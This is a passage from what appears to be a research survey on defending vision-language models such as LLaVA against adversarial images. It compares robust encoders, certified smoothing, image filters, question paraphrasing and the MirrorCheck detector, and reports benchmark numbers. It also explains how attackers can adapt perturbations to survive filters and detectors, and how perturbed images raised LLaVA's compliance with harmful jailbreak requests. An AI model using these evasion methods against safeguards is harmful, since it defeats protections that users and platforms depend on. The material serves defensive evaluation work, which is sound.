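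| Model | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4 | 30.5 | 20.7 |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
| Δ²LLaVA, 4/255 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 43.9 |
| Δ²LLaVA, 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

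ΔLLaVA has the best results of any defence in this section. At 4/255, it keeps more than 80 per cent of its caption score under an attack that reduces the ordinary model's score almost to zero, and it loses almost nothing on clean photos.

Most of the improvement comes from the new encoder. The second stage adds about 4 points to the caption score at 4/255 and helps more with answers at 8/255, raising accuracy from 41.1 to 52.4 per cent. These gains may not come from the language side alone, because Wang and colleagues kept training the encoder slowly during this stage. When they tried the second stage on a LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, training collapsed. ΔCLIP is also a larger network than FARE's encoder and trained on better captions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of early adversarial training.

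The targeted attack at 16/255 succeeded only 3.3 per cent of the time against the stronger Δ²LLaVA, but it still badly damaged the model's captions. For two of the six target texts, the model never wrote the target, but its caption scores fell to 42.1 and 52.1, less than half the clean score.

These defences are expensive. Training ΔCLIP took about a week on a pod of Google's TPU v4 chips, which a company that trains its own encoders can afford but most people who download an encoder cannot.

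### Deciding which changes matter

FARE penalises every shift in the embedding equally, although some shifts change what the image seems to show and others hardly matter. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, weight the directions. Their method, TRAG, takes the ImageNet class names and measures how CLIP's text vector for each one moves when the vectors for its words change slightly. Directions in which the text vector moves a lot presumably carry meaning. If $\Delta r$ is the difference between the altered photo's new embedding and the clean photo's original one, both scaled to length 1, the penalty is

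$$\Delta r^\top M_x\, \Delta r$$

where the matrix $M_x$ gives more weight to those directions, and draws mostly on the class names that fit the photo $x$. With the identity matrix in place of $M_x$, this would be FARE's penalty on scaled vectors. Suppose there are two directions and $M_x = \mathrm{diag}(1.5,\, 0.5)$. A shift of 0.2 then costs 0.06 in the first direction and 0.02 in the second, where the identity matrix would charge 0.04 for either. TRAG adds this penalty to TeCoA's loss.

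LLaVA-1.5 was attacked at 2/255 with the same kind of attack series that Schlarmann and colleagues used. Its COCO score was 73.5 with TRAG, 70.1 with FARE and 40.4 with TeCoA, and its VQAv2 accuracy was 51.1 per cent with TRAG and 50.7 per cent with FARE. On clean images, the caption scores with TRAG and FARE were within half a point of each other.

So the October 2026 method is at best a small improvement on the 2024 one. FARE's score varies far more than that between studies, since Schlarmann and colleagues measured 53.6 at the same budget. The attack on answers may also have been too weak, because for both encoders the full series left more VQAv2 answers correct than APGD alone, even though the series normally begins with APGD. Cui and colleagues' LLaVA tests are untargeted, so they don't show whether TRAG would stop an attacker from planting a particular picture.

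### A guaranteed limit on the embedding

Every result so far depends on how hard the attacker searched. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, offer a proof instead. They add random noise to the photo many times and average the resulting embeddings. Let $S = (1+c)/2$, where $c$ is the average cosine between the noisy copies' embeddings and the clean one, and let $\sigma$ be the strength of the noise. For any change of total length at most $\rho$, the smoothed embedding $\hat f(x')$ of the altered photo then satisfies

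$$\cos\big(\hat f(x'),\, f(x)\big) \;\geq\; 2\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(S) - \rho/\sigma\big) - 1$$

provided $\Phi^{-1}(S)$ exceeds $\rho/\sigma$. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bound holds for every possible attack within that length, including ones nobody has invented. To raise $S$, Xia and colleagues train a small network that removes noise before the encoder and another that tidies up the features after it.

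The guarantee covers only small changes. For CLIP, the cosine is guaranteed to stay above 0.5 for changes of length up to 0.455 on average, where length is the square root of the summed squared changes over all pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value of a 224-pixel image by 2/255 gives a length of about 3.0, and 16/255 gives about 24. The guarantee therefore covers a uniform change of about 0.3/255.

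A cosine of 0.5 isn't much protection, since Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.47 between two CLIP image vectors. And the bound applies to the summary vector, which LLaVA doesn't use.

In practice, the smoothed encoder withstands larger perturbations than the proof guarantees. Under APGD, the cosine stayed above 0.5 for 98.0 per cent of images at a perturbation length of 2, but for only 5.4 per cent at a length of 8, or about 5/255 per value. Ordinary projected gradient descent at length 8 left 79.8 per cent above 0.5, so a defender who tested only with that method would have thought the encoder fairly safe.

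### Filtering the image

A cheaper idea is to clean the picture before the model receives it. Jia and colleagues tested six filters against their IAU-FOA attack on six commercial models, with 100 pairs of pictures per model and a budget of 16/255. The average success rates, in per cent, were:

| Filter | IAU-FOA | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 | 63.8 |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 80.3 | 55.7 |
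| Colour depth cut to 4 bits | 77.8 | 50.8 |
| Total-variation smoothing | 73.7 | 49.5 |
| ComDefend, learned compression | 61.8 | 37.0 |
| Median filter, 3 by 3 pixels | 60.5 | 34.3 |
| DISCO, learned purification | 58.7 | 29.7 |

JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploads, barely reduces the attack's success. The median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the small square around it and does almost as well as DISCO, a trained network. Even so, more than half of the attacks succeed.

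The remaining 41 per cent under DISCO may include incorrect captions, because an attempt counts as a failure in this test whenever the caption doesn't resemble the target, even if it only describes "a blurry grey object". The comparison also leaves out how the filters affect captions of clean photos.

Jia and colleagues don't describe adapting the attack to any of the filters. An attacker who knows the filter $q$ can put it inside the objective:

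$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \; 1 - \cos\big(f(q(I+\delta)),\, e^*\big)$$

An attacker can include the filter in the search and look for changes that still work after filtering. A median filter erases a change that raises a single pixel by 16 steps and leaves its neighbours alone. If the attack raises a whole block of pixels by 16, the median also rises by 16 and the change survives, so the gradient through the filter favours blocks over single pixels. JPEG compression rounds numbers, which gives no useful gradient, but the attacker can run real compression when computing the embedding and use a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the defender picks filters at random, the attacker can average over the possible choices. The filtered success rates are therefore closer to a lower bound than an upper bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

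### Asking the question in other ways

*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) describes a defence by paraphrase, decomposition and aggregation, which changes the user's question but not the image. A language model rewrites the question in five ways and splits each version into three simple questions about the image. The vision-language model answers all fifteen, and the defence combines the answers and takes a vote. For "What is on the lawn?", the simple questions might be whether there is an animal, whether it has fur and how many legs are visible.

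Against projected gradient descent at 2/255, PDA raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on VQAv2 from 44.5 to 75.4 per cent, with no loss on clean photos. Captions improved much less. The attack had lowered their similarity score against human descriptions from 0.858 to 0.753, and PDA raised it only to 0.774, while FARE reached 0.806.

Xu and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the defence and averaged their gradients over many paraphrases and decompositions. Accuracy on VQAv2 with PDA stayed between 70 and 74 per cent. But the attack was weak even without the defence, leaving the undefended model with 44.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 2.9 per cent after the series of attacks in *Robust CLIP* at the same budget. Averaging over both paraphrases and decompositions also did less damage than averaging over decompositions alone, which suggests that the search was noisy. PDA has not been tested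 against a stronger attacker who knows about it.

PDA may also fail against embedding matching for a more basic reason. Rewording the question can disrupt an end-to-end attack, but an embedding match doesn't depend on the question. If the dog photo has the embedding of a sports car, all fifteen answers will describe a car, and the vote will select that wrong answer.

The measured gains are small. With AttackVLM's images, PDA raised accuracy from 75 to 79 per cent on VQAv2 and from 56 to 61 per cent on ImageNet-D, a set of generated pictures for testing recognition. On clean ImageNet-D pictures, it raised LLaVA's accuracy from 62.5 to 75.8 per cent. If AttackVLM's victim was the same LLaVA model, PDA helped less under attack than without one, so the gain may have little to do with undoing the perturbation. The same doubt applies to the tests on commercial models. PDA raised GPT-5's accuracy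 on VQAv2 from 81 to 90 per cent with images made against LLaVA, but Xu and colleagues give no score for clean images for comparison.

The full defence takes 15.5 seconds per image on the larger LLaVA-1.5, compared with 4.5 seconds without it.

### Drawing the caption

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) detects attacks by comparing the picture with the model's description of it. An image generator produces a new image from the caption, and several encoders compare that image with the original. If the photo shows a dog but the caption describes a sports car, the generated image shows a car, the similarity is low, and the detector flags the photo. At best, this warns the user not to trust the caption, but it can't recover the correct one.

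Fares and colleagues used equal numbers of clean and altered photos, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The version of their detector that picks its generator and encoders at random reached 0.94 on BLIP-2 with AttackVLM's transferred images and 0.99 with its query-based ones. It reached 0.85 on LLaVA, with a different attack, but only 0.67 on MiniGPT-4, where three competing detectors scored 0.85.

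The low figure may overstate the problem, because AttackVLM changed MiniGPT-4's replies only modestly in the original study. When a perturbed photo still gets a correct caption, the detector has nothing to find, but the photo counts as a miss. High figures can make a detector look more useful than it is. If errors fall equally on clean and altered photos, an accuracy of 0.94 means 6 false alarms per 100 clean photos. On a site where one photo in a thousand is altered, the detector would flag about 60 clean photos for each altered one it caught.

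MirrorCheck would miss a successful embedding-matching attack if it used the same encoder as the attacker. The attack moves the dog photo's embedding towards that of a sports car, and the detector then checks whether the photo's embedding resembles that of a generated image of a sports car. To avoid this, MirrorCheck picks encoders at random from a collection and adds slight noise to their weights. That should work against perturbations specific to one encoder, but it may work less well against M-Attack and its successors, whose perturbations match many encoders at once. Fares and colleagues don't include those attacks in their tests.

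One test used an attacker with full knowledge of the defence, who optimises for both the wrong caption and a high similarity score, averaging over the random choices. With seven or more encoders, detection stayed above 98 per cent, but the test used only 10 pairs of pictures and 100 steps per attack. Detection was also higher than the roughly 92 per cent reported for the same model, UniDiffuser, against transferred AttackVLM images, which were not optimised to evade detection. An attacker who tries to evade a detector shouldn't be easier to catch than one who ignores it, so the attack tested was probably far from the strongest available.

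### Jailbreaks with and without the disguise

Against a compositional jailbreak, robust encoders, filters and MirrorCheck all target the perturbation that hides the harmful subject. If they succeed, the model interprets the disguised image as the harmless picture a person sees, or rejects it. None of them stops an attacker who sends the forbidden picture undisguised. A robust encoder will represent that picture faithfully, and MirrorCheck will find that the caption matches it. PDA's extra questions would also be about the real subject.

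The jailbreak test in *Robust CLIP* shows the same limit, though it used an end-to-end attack and requests written as text. Out of 40 harmful requests, LLaVA complied with 12 to 14 when the image had no perturbation, whichever encoder it used. A perturbation of 16/255 raised this to 24 with ordinary CLIP, but the count was only 14 with TeCoA and 15 with FARE. The robust encoders removed nearly all of the attack's effect but did not reduce LLaVA's compliance when the image was unperturbed. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness.

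Safety training that covers the combined request, such as the text-only unlearning that Chakraborty and colleagues tested on LLaVA, addresses the compositional attack itself. Stopping the disguise still has some value, because an ordinary image filter can catch an attacker who has to send the real picture. But *Jailbreak in Pieces* sets no limit on the pixel changes, and robust encoders are trained to resist small ones. At 64/255, LLaVA complied with 23 of the 40 requests with either robust encoder.
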